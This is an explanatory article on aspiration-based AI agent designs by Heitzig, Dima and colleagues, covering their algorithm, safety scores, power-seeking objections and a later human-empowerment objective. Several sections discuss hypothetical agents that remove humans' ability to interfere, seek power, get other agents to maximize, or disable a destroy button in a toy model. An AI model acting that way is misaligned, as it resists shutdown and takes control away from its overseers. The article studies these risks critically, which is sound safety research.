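# The informal case for aspiration-based AI agents (Simon Dima, Jobst Heitzig and co-authors, 2024)

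## What the authors propose

Aspiration-based design is a way to build AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions while carrying out a task. In most theory of such agents, the agent should maximize a quantity, such as profit or points in a game. In an aspiration-based design, the user instead sets conditions that the result must meet, and the agent looks for a way to meet them. Proponents hope this makes powerful agents less prone to extreme behavior.

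The *Informal introduction* states the idea in plain language. It opened the sequence "Aspiration-based designs" on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. According to Jobst Heitzig's author page, it was posted on 28 April 2024, and two more technical posts and an outlook followed within six minutes. The Alignment Forum's page on AI Safety Camp gives the full byline as B Jacobs, Jobst Heitzig, Simon Fischer and Simon Dima.

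The four wrote for a larger team called SatisfIA. Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), leads it. In spring 2024 about a dozen people worked on the project for a few hours a week. Some joined through AI Safety Camp, a non-profit that brings researchers together to work on open problems in AI risk, or through a similar program called SPAR, and others were interns from the French Écoles Normales Supérieures. SatisfIA's website lists Jacobs as a student of moral science at Ghent and Dima as a master's student in computer science at the École Normale Supérieure.

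Dima also co-wrote the sequence's *Outlook* post with Heitzig, Oliver and colleagues (2024) and is the first author listed on the group's later paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). That paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order is weak evidence about who did what.

The introduction contains no results, and the authors tell impatient readers to skip it. They call the work exploratory, say that team members have a wide variety of opinions about it, and present their main claims as working hypotheses that readers can assume without believing.

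### Maximizers

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does, or with what probabilities, in each situation. The formal version in the paper by Dima and colleagues takes the state of the environment and the agent's memory as inputs and returns probabilities for the next action and the next memory. An aspiration-based agent needs this memory to keep track of its current target.

An objective function assigns a number to each state or history of the world. On the conventional view, a good agent follows the policy with the highest expected value of that number. But objective functions are nearly always proxies for something harder to measure. A hospital manager, for example, might track waiting times to gauge the quality of patient care. Shortening waits a little probably helps patients, but a manager who pursues only short waits will eventually turn away the sickest people.

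This is usually called Goodhart's law, and SatisfIA's website quotes the standard slogan, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan is slightly awkward for this group because their agents also have targets. Their argument depends on the narrower Goodhart effect, in which pushing a proxy measure beyond some point makes the thing it stands for worse.

The authors define a maximizer as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function, runs an optimization algorithm to find the action with the highest predicted value of that function (at least approximately), and then outputs that action. The definition has to mention running an optimization because any agent's behavior maximizes some function. A thermostat's behavior, for example, maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever the thermostat did and 0 to everything else. Since anyone can construct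 such a function after the fact, a definition based only on behavior would count everything as a maximizer, and advice against building maximizers would apply to any agent.

The drawback is that nobody can recognize a maximizer from its behavior alone, without knowing how it computes its choices. This probably partly explains why the group insists on decision algorithms that people write by hand.

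Their central hypothesis, Hypothesis III in the post, is that nobody should allow an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities across most domains) to aim to maximize any function of the state or history of the world. Other optimization may be acceptable, such as an agent maximizing the randomness of its own policy within limits, because that randomness is a property of how the agent chooses its actions, not of the world.

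### Aspirations and their neighbors

An aspiration is a goal stated as constraints that the outcome, or its probability distribution, must meet. In the post's example, a spaceship's position one week from now, averaged over the possible outcomes, should be the L1 Lagrange point. This is a spot between two bodies, such as the Sun and the Earth, where a craft can keep pace with both. The standard deviation of the position should be at most 100 km, and the ship's speed relative to the point at most 1 km/h. A plan with a standard deviation of 5 km fulfills the goal as well as one with 90 km, if both meet the other conditions.

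Heitzig had used a more everyday example in *SatisfIA – AI that satisfies without overdoing it* (2023), a project proposal for AI Safety Camp. An AI butler should make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, within ten minutes, for at most a dollar, with at least 95% probability of success. He contrasts this with a butler told to make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible.

*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), the second post in the sequence, sets out the mathematics for an agent with a single evaluation metric. This metric is a measured quantity relevant to the task, such as a stock of apples, and more of it is not necessarily better. Each step changes the metric by an amount the group calls the Delta. The Total is the sum of the Deltas over one task, and the expected Total is its probability-weighted average. The user asks for an expected Total equal to some number or, in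 a later variant, within some interval.

Dima and colleagues extend this to several metrics at once. Their example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, at no more than one euro each. For *o* oranges and *a* apples costing *c* euros in total, the aspiration is the set of all combinations where *o*, *a* ≥ 0 and *c* ≤ *o* + *a* = 10. The set includes both nine apples and an orange for eight euros and ten oranges for ten euros, and the agent has no formula that ranks one above the other.

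The proposal resembles the older idea of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough by a set standard. If the standard is "at least ten apples", a satisficer may strip the whole orchard, which an aspiration of nine to eleven apples rules out. SatisfIA's website calls the two approaches fundamentally different because a satisficer still has an objective function for which more is better. Formally, the difference is smaller, because if the top of the aspiration interval is raised to the highest value the agent can reach, the aspiration becomes a satisficing goal with extra criteria for choosing among the plans that pass.

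Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, means choosing at random from the top-ranked fraction of a base distribution of actions. The base might be what a human would plausibly do, and the fraction the best tenth by expected return. A quantilizer therefore still needs a scale on which higher is better. It also relies on chance to avoid dangerous options, whereas Heitzig wants to rely largely on explicit safety scores.

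Dima and colleagues consider the Decision Transformer the approach most similar to their own. It is a neural network that a user prompts with a desired return, and it then produces actions meant to achieve that return. Its goal is of the same type as the simplest aspiration, which is to make the expected return equal a given number. However, a Decision Transformer learns its behavior from data, while the SatisfIA agent plans with a model. Active inference is at the other extreme, with a goal that specifies an entire probability distribution over what the agent will observe. Dima and colleagues place their own goals in between, because a single number is too restrictive for many applications and the space of all distributions seems too wide to study formally.

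### The decision loop

The agent consists of a world model and a decision algorithm. The world model represents the environment, and the agent uses it to predict the results of its actions. The decision algorithm uses those predictions to choose an action.

1. The agent accepts a task in the form of an aspiration.
2. It works out which expected Totals it can still bring about from its current state, and which would remain possible after each available action. These ranges are the feasibility intervals.
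3. It gives every action a target of its own. If the current target lies inside the action's feasibility interval, the action inherits it. Otherwise the action gets the nearest value that it can reach.
4. It scores the actions on safety, and perhaps on how neatly they serve the task, and picks one or more candidates.
5. It randomizes between the candidates, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
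6. It acts and observes what happens.
7. It updates the target to allow for good or bad luck, so that the original goal is still met in expectation. This is aspiration propagation. Then it returns to step 2.

In the group's shopping example, an agent at home can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay in. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market, the agent buys one or two packs of three apples, so the feasibility interval there runs from 3 to 6. Walking has the same interval. The interval for public transport runs from 2 to 4, two thirds of those values, and staying home yields 0.

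Suppose the target is an expected three apples and the agent takes public transport. Three is the midpoint of the interval for public transport, 2 to 4, and the agent keeps the same relative position when it updates its target. If it arrives in time, its new target is 4.5, the midpoint between 3 and 6, and it tosses a coin between buying one pack and two. If it arrives late, its new target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 3, as the user asked. If the agent walks instead, three is the bottom of the interval for walking, so its target at the market is also the bottom of the interval there, and it buys one pack.

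Both trips fulfill the aspiration exactly. The walker always comes home with three apples, while the passenger comes home with none, three or six with equal probability. A user who cares about this difference has to include that preference in the aspiration or rely on step 4.

Step 5 is needed when no single action can meet the target. If the target is one apple, for example, staying home yields too few and both trips yield too many. The agent can then give staying home a target of 0 and public transport a target of 2, and toss a coin to choose between them. The second post has a proof that setting targets this way achieves the requested average whenever the goal is feasible and the model is correct.

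Most of the safety case depends on step 4, where the algorithm leaves a lot open. In the version with several metrics, the agent can draw its candidates from sets of suitable actions by any procedure, random or not, and the average still comes out right. Dima and colleagues want to guide this choice with safety criteria, which are formal scores for how risky an action or plan looks, largely independent of particular human values. Possible criteria include how much the action changes the environment, how novel the behavior is, and how much power to alter the world it would leave the agent with. Another working hypothesis is that useful scores of this kind exist.

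### Three design commitments

Hypothesis IV is that the core decision algorithm must be hard-coded. People write it in advance and keep it separate from the world model, rather than letting it emerge from training, so that someone can verify and, ideally, prove its properties. This rules out any agent that consists of a single trained network, including the Decision Transformer, which the authors name as the design closest to their own.

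It also rules out the leading agents of late 2026. These run on large language models, which store knowledge of the world and the tendency to pick one action over another in the same trained weights. Developers surround the network with ordinary code that calls tools, limits permissions and sometimes blocks a step, but the network chooses the actions. The authors acknowledged in 2024 that systems built on language models were not modular in their sense, and took some encouragement from prominent researchers who favored modular designs. The strongest systems have not adopted such designs since. A learned network could still serve as the world model under hypothesis IV if a hand-written planner ran on top of it and could extract usable states and probabilities from it, but that is a demanding condition.

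Hypothesis V is that planning should be studied before learning. The group assumes for now that the agent already has a fixed and sufficiently good probabilistic model, and asks only how it should decide. They don't think real agents will have such a model, but assuming one lets them study the decision rule without the complications of learning. They came to this view after trying the opposite order.

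In 2023 Clément Dumas did a final-year bachelor's internship at PIK under Heitzig's supervision (Dumas, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward. Over two months Dumas adapted two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and its neural-network version DQN, so that the agent would aim for a given expected gain, written ℵ. Dumas and Heitzig reported mixed preliminary results in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023). The group later attributed the difficulties more to the learning algorithms than to the aspiration-based policies they wanted to study.

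Heitzig's November 2023 proposal to AI Safety Camp still planned to rely mostly on variants of reinforcement learning, so the shift away from that approach was probably complete only in the following months. Heitzig credits the change to conversations at two AI safety venues, comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and proposals for AI that is safe by design, including the Open Agency Architecture by the researcher known as davidad. Heitzig then rewrote the planning algorithms from agentmodels.org, an online textbook, to work with aspirations. The group reports that this worked much better.

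Hypothesis VIII concerns the amount of computation required. An agent with two possible actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, so no method that searches through a sizable share of them can work. Control theorists avoid the search by working backward from the end of the task with Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can come next. Dima and colleagues compute their feasibility intervals in the same way, so the computation needed for preparation grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, which is at most 20,000 in the example.

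To find the two ends of a feasibility interval, the basic algorithm calculates the expected Total of a hypothetical policy that maximizes it and of another that minimizes it. The agent is still not a maximizer under the glossary's definition, because it does not go on to output the maximizing action. Read literally, though, Hypothesis III rules out this calculation. It allows optimization inside the decision process only for functions that depend on more than the state or history of the world, and the highest reachable Total depends on nothing else. The authors evidently mean to forbid acting on the maximum, not calculating it. Even so, an agent built this way could retrieve the maximizing policy with a single lookup, which might not reassure someone worried about bugs or later modifications.

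## Why targets might be safer, and the objections

The argument for aspirations starts from two concerns. Concern I is that humanity may be unable to avoid developing AGI, which Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors assume needs no justification. Concern II is that nobody may be able to implement an objective function that would be safe to maximize. The authors conclude that AI safety researchers should put considerably more effort into designs that don't rely on maximizing an objective function.

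Under concern I, people can't simply decline to build AGI. If they could, concern II would be a reason not to build it, and the search for a different design would be less urgent.

The argument also needs two assumptions that the post leaves mostly implicit. The first is that an imperfect objective becomes dangerous when a capable agent maximizes it. The SatisfIA team says this outright on its website, calling maximization unsafe if the objective is "not perfectly aligned with actually desired outcomes". The second is that an agent with a target for the same imperfect metric would be safer. This is plausible because an agent with a moderate target optimizes the metric less strongly, which makes a Goodhart effect less likely. A target also tends to leave many acceptable plans, whereas maximization typically leaves only one, so an agent with a target can pick a plan that looks safe.

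Hypothesis III, the ban on maximizing any function of the world's state or history, is a stronger claim than the conclusion that alternatives deserve research effort. Looking for alternatives is reasonable if maximization might be unsafe, but a ban makes sense only if the alternatives are less dangerous. Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors offer the ban only as a working hypothesis and don't claim to have derived it.

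### Do the same reasons count against aspirations?

Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors give four reasons for concern II: moral ambiguity, humanity's record of disagreement, the difficulty of formalizing values, and the difficulty of verifying that an agent complies with them. Somebody also has to choose the metrics and bounds of an aspiration, so any of these might be a problem for aspirations too.

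There may be no utility function that captures every relevant ethical consideration, since philosophers dispute whether there are moral truths at all and welfare economists have similar disputes. Even if there is one, people have long struggled to agree on values and may not find it before AGI arrives. Aspirations still require moral choices. The agent that Dima and colleagues describe can avoid merging its metrics into a single value only because whoever wrote the aspiration set has already made the trade-offs. The customer who orders ten pieces of fruit has decided that oranges and apples are interchangeable and that a euro apiece is acceptable.

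An aspiration requires less agreement than a utility function because it only separates acceptable outcomes from the rest, while a utility function ranks every pair. Two flatmates who like their tea at 72°C and 78°C would disagree about what to maximize, but both might accept anything between 70°C and 80°C. Aspirations don't help when no outcome is acceptable to everyone, which may be the case for abortion or the distribution of wealth.

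Most tasks are much narrower than that. Heitzig and colleagues use the example of how many apples to buy and how much money to spend at most, which nobody needs a theory of the good to decide. Even for a narrow task, a maximizer's objective has to include everything people care about, because the maximizer will trade away anything left out. A butler that needs only a 95% chance of serving proper tea can stop at the first kettle, but one that maximizes the probability has a reason to buy a second kettle, then a generator, then a lock for the kitchen door, since each makes success slightly more likely.

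The agent can also steal the tea if stealing satisfies the constraints. A narrow aspiration gives it no reason to either sacrifice or protect everything else, so that protection has to come from how the agent's plan is chosen from the acceptable ones.

Narrow tasks are clearly easier to formalize, because quantities such as milliliters and euros are easy to measure. Someone who asks an AGI to do something broader, such as cut malaria deaths by a third, can still measure the deaths but would struggle to write down which methods are acceptable.

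Aspirations in themselves do little to make an agent easier to verify. *The informal case for aspiration-based AI agents* raises the concern that a full utility function would be too complicated for anyone to check that the agent follows it. A hand-written aspiration-based planner with one simple metric is easier to check because its goal is simple and its code is readable, but the same is true of a hand-written maximizer with one simple metric.

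### The burden on the safety criteria

The case for narrow tasks depends heavily on hypothesis VI, that useful safety criteria exist. Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors compare these criteria very roughly to advice such as caution, modesty, patience and humility. They try to formalize most of them with Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. An agent could apply the resulting scores without knowing what people want, which would sidestep moral disagreement.

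These scores only partly avoid the need for value judgments. A score for environmental change may be about the same for demolishing an empty building as for demolishing an inhabited one, unless someone tells the agent which changes matter. An agent with several scores also needs a rule for how much novelty to accept in exchange for less change. Choosing that rule is a value judgment, though probably a less divisive one than choosing a complete theory of welfare.

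Hypothesis VI is also in tension with hypothesis III. The amount of change in the environment is a function of the world's history, so an agent that always picks the plan with the least expected change, among those that meet its target, is maximizing the negative of such a function. "The informal case for aspiration-based AI agents" partly avoids this by asking for actions that appear "rather safe", not the safest ones. A cap on each score would fit the paper's philosophy better, since each safety criterion would then be another aspiration.

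### Limits that the authors admit

The post treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment. The authors call this an abstraction that simplifies early discussion, and they consider it essential to extend the work to agents that are part of their environment. A real agent runs on hardware it can affect, and if it can rewrite its own code, a carefully verified decision algorithm may not stay in place.

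Hypothesis V's assumption of a good enough world model also matters for safety. The agent uses the same model to meet its target and to score its plans for safety, so one error can spoil both. If the model omits a solvent's toxicity, a plan that uses the solvent may look both effective and harmless.

The most worrying problem, admitted in a footnote, is that an agent that never maximizes anything might still get others to do it. An agent asked for a certain expected profit, for example, might write a program that maximizes profit and switch the program off when the target is in reach. Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors suggest an additional rule against causing other agents to maximize, but leave it outside the scope of the project. Such a rule would be hard to state, because anyone who buys from a profit-seeking company encourages some maximization.

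### A few trillion paperclips

In the comments on LessWrong, one reader argued that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. Suppose an agent wants a few trillion paperclips and no more. If people find out, they will shut it down, so even with this finite target, the most certain way to get the paperclips may be to remove humanity's ability to interfere.

Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and described aspirations as potentially necessary for safety but not a complete plan. In his view, an AI system's goals always come, directly or indirectly, from a task that an authorized human gives it, so a conflict with the system is ultimately a conflict between people. He thought the system should reject an order for a trillion paperclips because filling it would probably interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, he suggested something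 like davidad's Open Agency Architecture, in which a human jury would have to approve the system's plans. He expected such a jury to reject almost all maximization-type goals.

In a separate exchange, he addressed the objection more directly. As he defines it, an allowable aspiration includes a desired probability of success well below 100%. Otherwise the agent would still be optimizing, because it would end up maximizing the probability of meeting its target. The commenter's agent attacks because that is the most certain way to get its paperclips. An agent that needs only a 95% chance of success has no reason to pursue the last few percent.

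This helps if a peaceful plan can reach a 95% chance of success, as it can for an order of a thousand paperclips. But a finite target can still be more than people will tolerate. If they would probably stop the production of three trillion paperclips, a peaceful plan might have a 10% chance, and an agent that has to reach 95% could do so only by overcoming their resistance.

For large tasks, the protection therefore comes from the system's refusal or from the jury. To refuse tasks because they conflict with other people's goals, a system has to know a lot about those goals and which of them deserve weight. That brings back much of the moral and formal difficulty that the group hoped to avoid with value-free safety criteria. A jury relies on human judgment instead, but it could also review a maximizer's plans, so it isn't a reason to prefer aspiration-based agents.

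### Do agents with targets seek power?

The paperclip story describes one agent with one goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues more generally that satisficers and quantilizers also tend to seek power.

Turner's example has three fruits. Let the cherry stand for what an agent can achieve if it lets people switch it off, and the apple and the banana for what it can achieve if it stays on. If a utility function makes the cherry best, swapping the cherry's value with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the banana's makes the banana best. So of all the ways to assign the same three values to the fruits, at least two thirds favor staying on.

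The result also applies to agents that don't always pick the best fruit. A satisficer, in Turner's definition, picks at random among all the options above a threshold. If only one fruit is good enough, then in two thirds of the arrangements the agent can get it only by staying on. The fraction rises if more of the options require staying on. The result holds because changing a parameter of the agent, such as its utility function, redirects it from one outcome to another, a property Turner calls retargetability.

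Turner and Tadepalli (2022) develop the idea in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. In one of their toy examples, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" rule that chooses A for every number is not retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

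This is a problem for SatisfIA because an aspiration is also a parameter. Turner even includes agents that grade plans by how close their expected utility is to some threshold. The simplest aspiration-based agent is nearly the same, with the expected Total in place of expected utility, so avoiding the concept of utility is not enough to avoid the argument.

The argument holds only if the options that power opens up include relabeled copies of the options available without it, so having more options is not enough. The fractions also cover every shuffling of the values, including goals that no user would choose, a limitation that Turner acknowledges. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines a range of power-seeking theorems, including Turner and Tadepalli's. Arguments for existential risk depend on a kind of instrumental convergence, the idea that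 agents with a wide variety of goals will pursue power because it helps them achieve those goals. Thorstad argues that the theorems fail to establish the kind these arguments require.

Heitzig accepted that Turner's argument covers maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers, and replied that his team recommends none of them. He was less convinced by Turner's broader claim that every rule based on expected utility has this tendency. He saw no formal proof, and suspected that the argument tacitly assumes an agent that chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies, which his agents don't do.

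That diagnosis is wrong. Turner states the broader claim as a theorem, which covers fully deterministic maximizers. The theorem is based on counting goals rather than policies. For most ways of shuffling the goal, a given decision rule leads toward power, however it works.

Heitzig's conclusion is better supported than his diagnosis. The theorem applies to decision rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available plans, and his agents also use safety scores. Swapping the values of the cherry and the apple changes which of them meets the target, but not how much power each requires. If the agent prefers plans that require less power, the symmetry behind the theorem breaks. Turner himself lists a built-in bias toward low-power outcomes as a way to avoid the theorem's result, and gives imitation of humans as an example.

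How much this helps depends on how demanding the target is. Suppose an agent discards every fruit that misses the target, then picks the remaining one that requires the least power. If the target is 10, two of the three fruits are worth 10 and the third is worth 0, the cherry meets the target in two thirds of the arrangements, and the agent then takes it and lets people switch it off. If only one fruit is worth 10, the cherry meets the target in one third of the arrangements. In the other two thirds, the agent stays on to get the only fruit that meets the target, so its safety score makes no difference. The reply therefore works only when many low-power outcomes are acceptable.

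The approach also requires a usable measure of power. Heitzig thinks scores for the agent's resources and control are an important class of safety criteria, but counting the states an agent could reach may take too much computation in a complex world. In 2024, his team was looking for approximations that need less computation.

### From aspirations to human power

Heitzig and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, later proposed a different design in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their agent's purpose is to increase a measure of the power of the humans around it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of this objective from explicit axioms.

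The agent doesn't try to learn what people actually want. It considers many goals that a person *might* have, each represented as a set of states of the world, and estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one (with a discount for delay in the 2026 version). With the authors' preferred setting, a person's power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²,

where *C* is the person's ability to attain a goal and the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can choose among four goals with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and the person has 0 bits.

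The 2026 paper combines people's power using *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the agent protects those with little power. At ξ = 1, the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, taking away one person's last binary choice can never raise *P* by empowering one other person who already has such a choice, but it can by empowering two. For example, if three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to zero bits while the others rise to three bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement because *P* rises. Protecting one person against gains to a million others takes a ξ of about 20. Setting ξ is therefore the kind of contested moral choice that the 2024 post gave as a reason to distrust objective functions.

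The last step extends *P* to a long-term value *L* that covers future times and uncertainty. The agent is then more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher *L*. In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the long-term power the agent expects after the action, measured in bits and adjusted for risk. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches full maximization. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because their metric will almost certainly miss subtle aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those aspects to undesirable values.

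This relaxes hypothesis III considerably. *L* is a function of the state of the world, and the agent's only purpose is to steer toward states where *L* is higher. A soft maximizer may not meet the glossary's definition of a maximizer, because it doesn't always output the best action it finds. But the 2024 post distinguished SatisfIA from "soft optimization" because such methods still rely on a utility function. In an informal list of rules for his lab's agents that same spring, Heitzig's first rule was never to attempt to optimize behavior with regard to any metric.

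Heitzig and Potham keep the old program's worry about over-optimizing a flawed proxy and its preference for measures that depend on the structure of the world and not on particular human values. They also mention a version closer to aspirations, in which the agent pursues something else under the constraint that *L* must not fall below its starting value. They leave this version out of their analysis and note that the constraint might be impossible to satisfy.

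In a small gridworld, Heitzig and Potham trained the soft maximizer five times with one human, whose goal it didn't know. Each time it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way. This is encouraging evidence that the objective can produce helpful behavior, but harder cases have so far been analyzed only in theory. In the 2026 paper's toy model, an agent has a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, but for most parameter settings it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the human of its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the soft maximizer might mislead people about each other's behavior, or gain more power for itself than for them. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the agent would cause them only when doing so increases human power as the metric measures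 it.

That defense assumes the metric is right, but people would most want the destroy button if the metric were wrong. Keeping β finite gives limited protection here. If the agent expects disabling the button to add one bit of long-term human power, then at β = 5 the agent is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to disable it as to leave it alone.

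## What the mathematics guarantees

Hypothesis VII in the *Informal introduction* is that designers can and should guarantee certain aspects of an agent's performance and behavior. The group has proved several guarantees about performance. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves that, for an agent with a single metric, the expected Total equals the target if the world model predicts the effects of actions correctly and the target lies within the feasibility interval of the starting state. No policy can meet a target outside that interval, so the algorithm succeeds whenever success is possible.

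The proof works backward from the end of the task. Once the task is over, the remaining Total can only be zero, so the target is zero and the agent meets it. For any earlier state, the assumption is that the agent will meet whatever target it has in the next state.

After each action, the agent sets a new target at the same relative position in the new state's feasibility interval as the old target had in the action's interval. Each end of the action's interval is the probability-weighted average of the corresponding ends of the possible next states' intervals, after adding the change in the metric along the way. A point a quarter of the way up the action's interval is therefore the same average of the points a quarter of the way up the next states' intervals. Before acting, the agent chooses among candidate actions with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.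 So if the guarantee holds for every possible next state, it also holds for the current one, and repeating this argument backward shows that it holds for the first state.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can never return to a state it has left. The second assumption still allows the agent to return to the same place, because a state includes the time.

### One average, very different risks

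The agent could meet the same target much more crudely by drawing lots, before it starts, between the policy that maximizes the expected Total and the one that minimizes it, then following the chosen policy to the end. With the right odds, the average Total is exactly the target. Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors use this lottery to prove that every feasible target has a policy that meets it, but reject the lottery itself as catastrophic for safety. In their example, an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature, might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

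The agent could instead randomize between the two extreme actions at every step. Over a long task the Total might then be moderate, but each action would still be extreme, and the authors don't know how to compute the right probability in practice.

The shopping trip shows how much plans with the same average can differ. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. If the agent is choosing between staying home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack of three. If it chooses public transport, it doesn't need to randomize between routes, because 2.5 is within that route's interval of 2 to 4, a quarter of the way up. If it reaches the market in time, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and otherwise one. In the extreme lottery, it walks to the market and buys two packs with probability 5/12, and otherwise stays home.

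| Plan | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Extreme lottery | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Of all plans with this average, the first has the lowest possible variance and the last has the highest, so a guarantee about the average rules out neither plan.

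Hitting the target on average is enough for the household in the example, because a surplus one week lowers the target for the next. The household eats about 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so it sets each week's target to 26 minus its current stock. This doesn't work for the climate, because there is only one climate and so no series of outcomes to average over.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's model being right. Suppose an agent with a target of 2.5 apples takes public transport, believing it has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time. If the chance is actually one half, the agent will bring home 1.875 apples on average.

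### Room to choose

The proposed safety benefit comes from the number of policies that meet a target. Heitzig (2024), in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, describes this in terms of dimensions. A policy for the shopping trip is a point in three-dimensional space, given by the probabilities of walking, of taking public transport, and of buying two packs once at the market. If *m* is the overall chance of reaching the market and *q* the chance of buying two packs there, the expected number of apples is 3*m*(1 + *q*). Only one point achieves the maximum of six, but every point with *m*(1 + *q*) = 5/6 achieves 2.5, and these points form a surface. Requiring a policy to meet an exact target typically removes only one dimension from a space that may have thousands.

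This leaves room to choose a safer policy, but it doesn't show that many of the policies on the surface are safe. The range of policies also narrows as the target rises, and at a target of six apples only the maximizing policy is left.

Few tasks need the precision of an exact target, and Heitzig suspects that very precise policies could be dangerous because they are so special. The third post therefore allows an aspiration interval, such as two to three apples, so that more policies qualify. The agent treats the midpoint of the interval much as it treated the single target, and never gives an action a wider interval than its current one. Any mixture of values from the candidates' intervals then stays within the current interval, and the same backward proof shows that the expected Total falls within the interval the user asked for.

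The guarantee also covers goals about the probability of success. If the metric is 1 when the task ends in an acceptable state and 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of success, so an interval from 0.95 to 1 expresses the tea butler's 95% requirement.

The algorithm doesn't always use its freedom to choose how to meet the target. When the target lies outside an action's feasibility interval, the agent clips it to the nearest end, and if it then takes that action, it behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task. The walker with a target of 2.5 does this harmlessly when it buys as few apples as it can. But an agent in charge of the climate might take an action after which every reachable average temperature is above the target, and then cool the planet by every available means. The expected temperature would still be a little above the target, but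 the methods could be drastic.

Clipping keeps results predictable. Suppose an agent can buy at most one apple a day and wants one apple in two days. With clipping, it gets exactly one. Dima, Heitzig and their co-authors also considered rescaling the target to each action's interval. This avoids the ends of the interval but makes the agent toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy, so it gets none, one or two apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

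"The informal case for aspiration-based AI agents" mentions that extreme behavior at the ends of the intervals could also be remedied by using two more moderate reference policies to define them. The agent would also not have to compute the maximizing policy, a task that fits poorly with hypothesis III. But it would have to reject targets outside this narrower range, and somebody would have to decide which policies count as moderate.

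### Fourteen apples

Heitzig tried two deliberately simple safety scores on another apple task to see how an agent might use its freedom. The agent has a week to come home with fourteen apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. On the first day, all thirteen options, from eating six to harvesting six, still allow it to come home with fourteen.

The aspiration score (squared extremity of aspiration) measures how close the target would be to either end of the range the agent could still achieve after an action. It is 0 when the target is in the middle of that range and 1 when it is at either end. An agent that minimizes the score harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then lies in the grass for the rest of the week, although Heitzig hoped that a low score would mean moderate behavior.

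The Delta score measures how extreme each day's harvest is. An agent that minimizes it does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two.

Heitzig then added the scores together and reported that the agent would still harvest six apples on the first day, then four, two and one. He concluded that these scores fail mainly because they cover only one step ahead and don't account for later actions.

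There is a mistake in the calculation for the combined score. For a first-day harvest of *a* apples, Heitzig minimizes (14 − *a*)² + *a*². But he defined both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so their sum is actually

(14 − *a*)²/1296 + *a*²/36.

On this scale, harvesting nothing scores about 0.15 and harvesting 6 apples scores about 1.05, so the agent harvests nothing on the first day. If it keeps minimizing the sum, it harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples on the first five days, then 4 and 5 in either order. It still harvests most of the apples in the last two days, but it never reaches its limit of 6.

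Heitzig's diagnosis is also only partly right. In this example, the aspiration score does take the future into account, because it depends on how much the agent would have to harvest per day after today. The Delta score depends only on today's harvest. Minimizing either score alone shifts the harvesting to the days it leaves out, so the two need to be balanced. If the agent combines them by counting only the worse score, which is one of several methods Heitzig lists, it harvests exactly two apples every day, which is as moderate as the task allows.

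Two crude scores can work well together, at least in a predictable orchard, but the result depends heavily on how someone combines them. Adding them without scaling puts the hardest day first, adding them with scaling puts the hard days last, and counting only the worse score spreads the work evenly. The theorems don't help with this choice, because the agent gets its fourteen apples in every case.

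Heitzig warns against strictly minimizing any combined safety score, however sophisticated, because the designers will probably have forgotten some aspect of safety, which would make the score another misspecified objective. He prefers that the agent choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × score). This is a soft choice like the one he and Potham later used for human power. The designer can set β so that the lowest-scoring action is, say, ten times as likely as the highest-scoring one.

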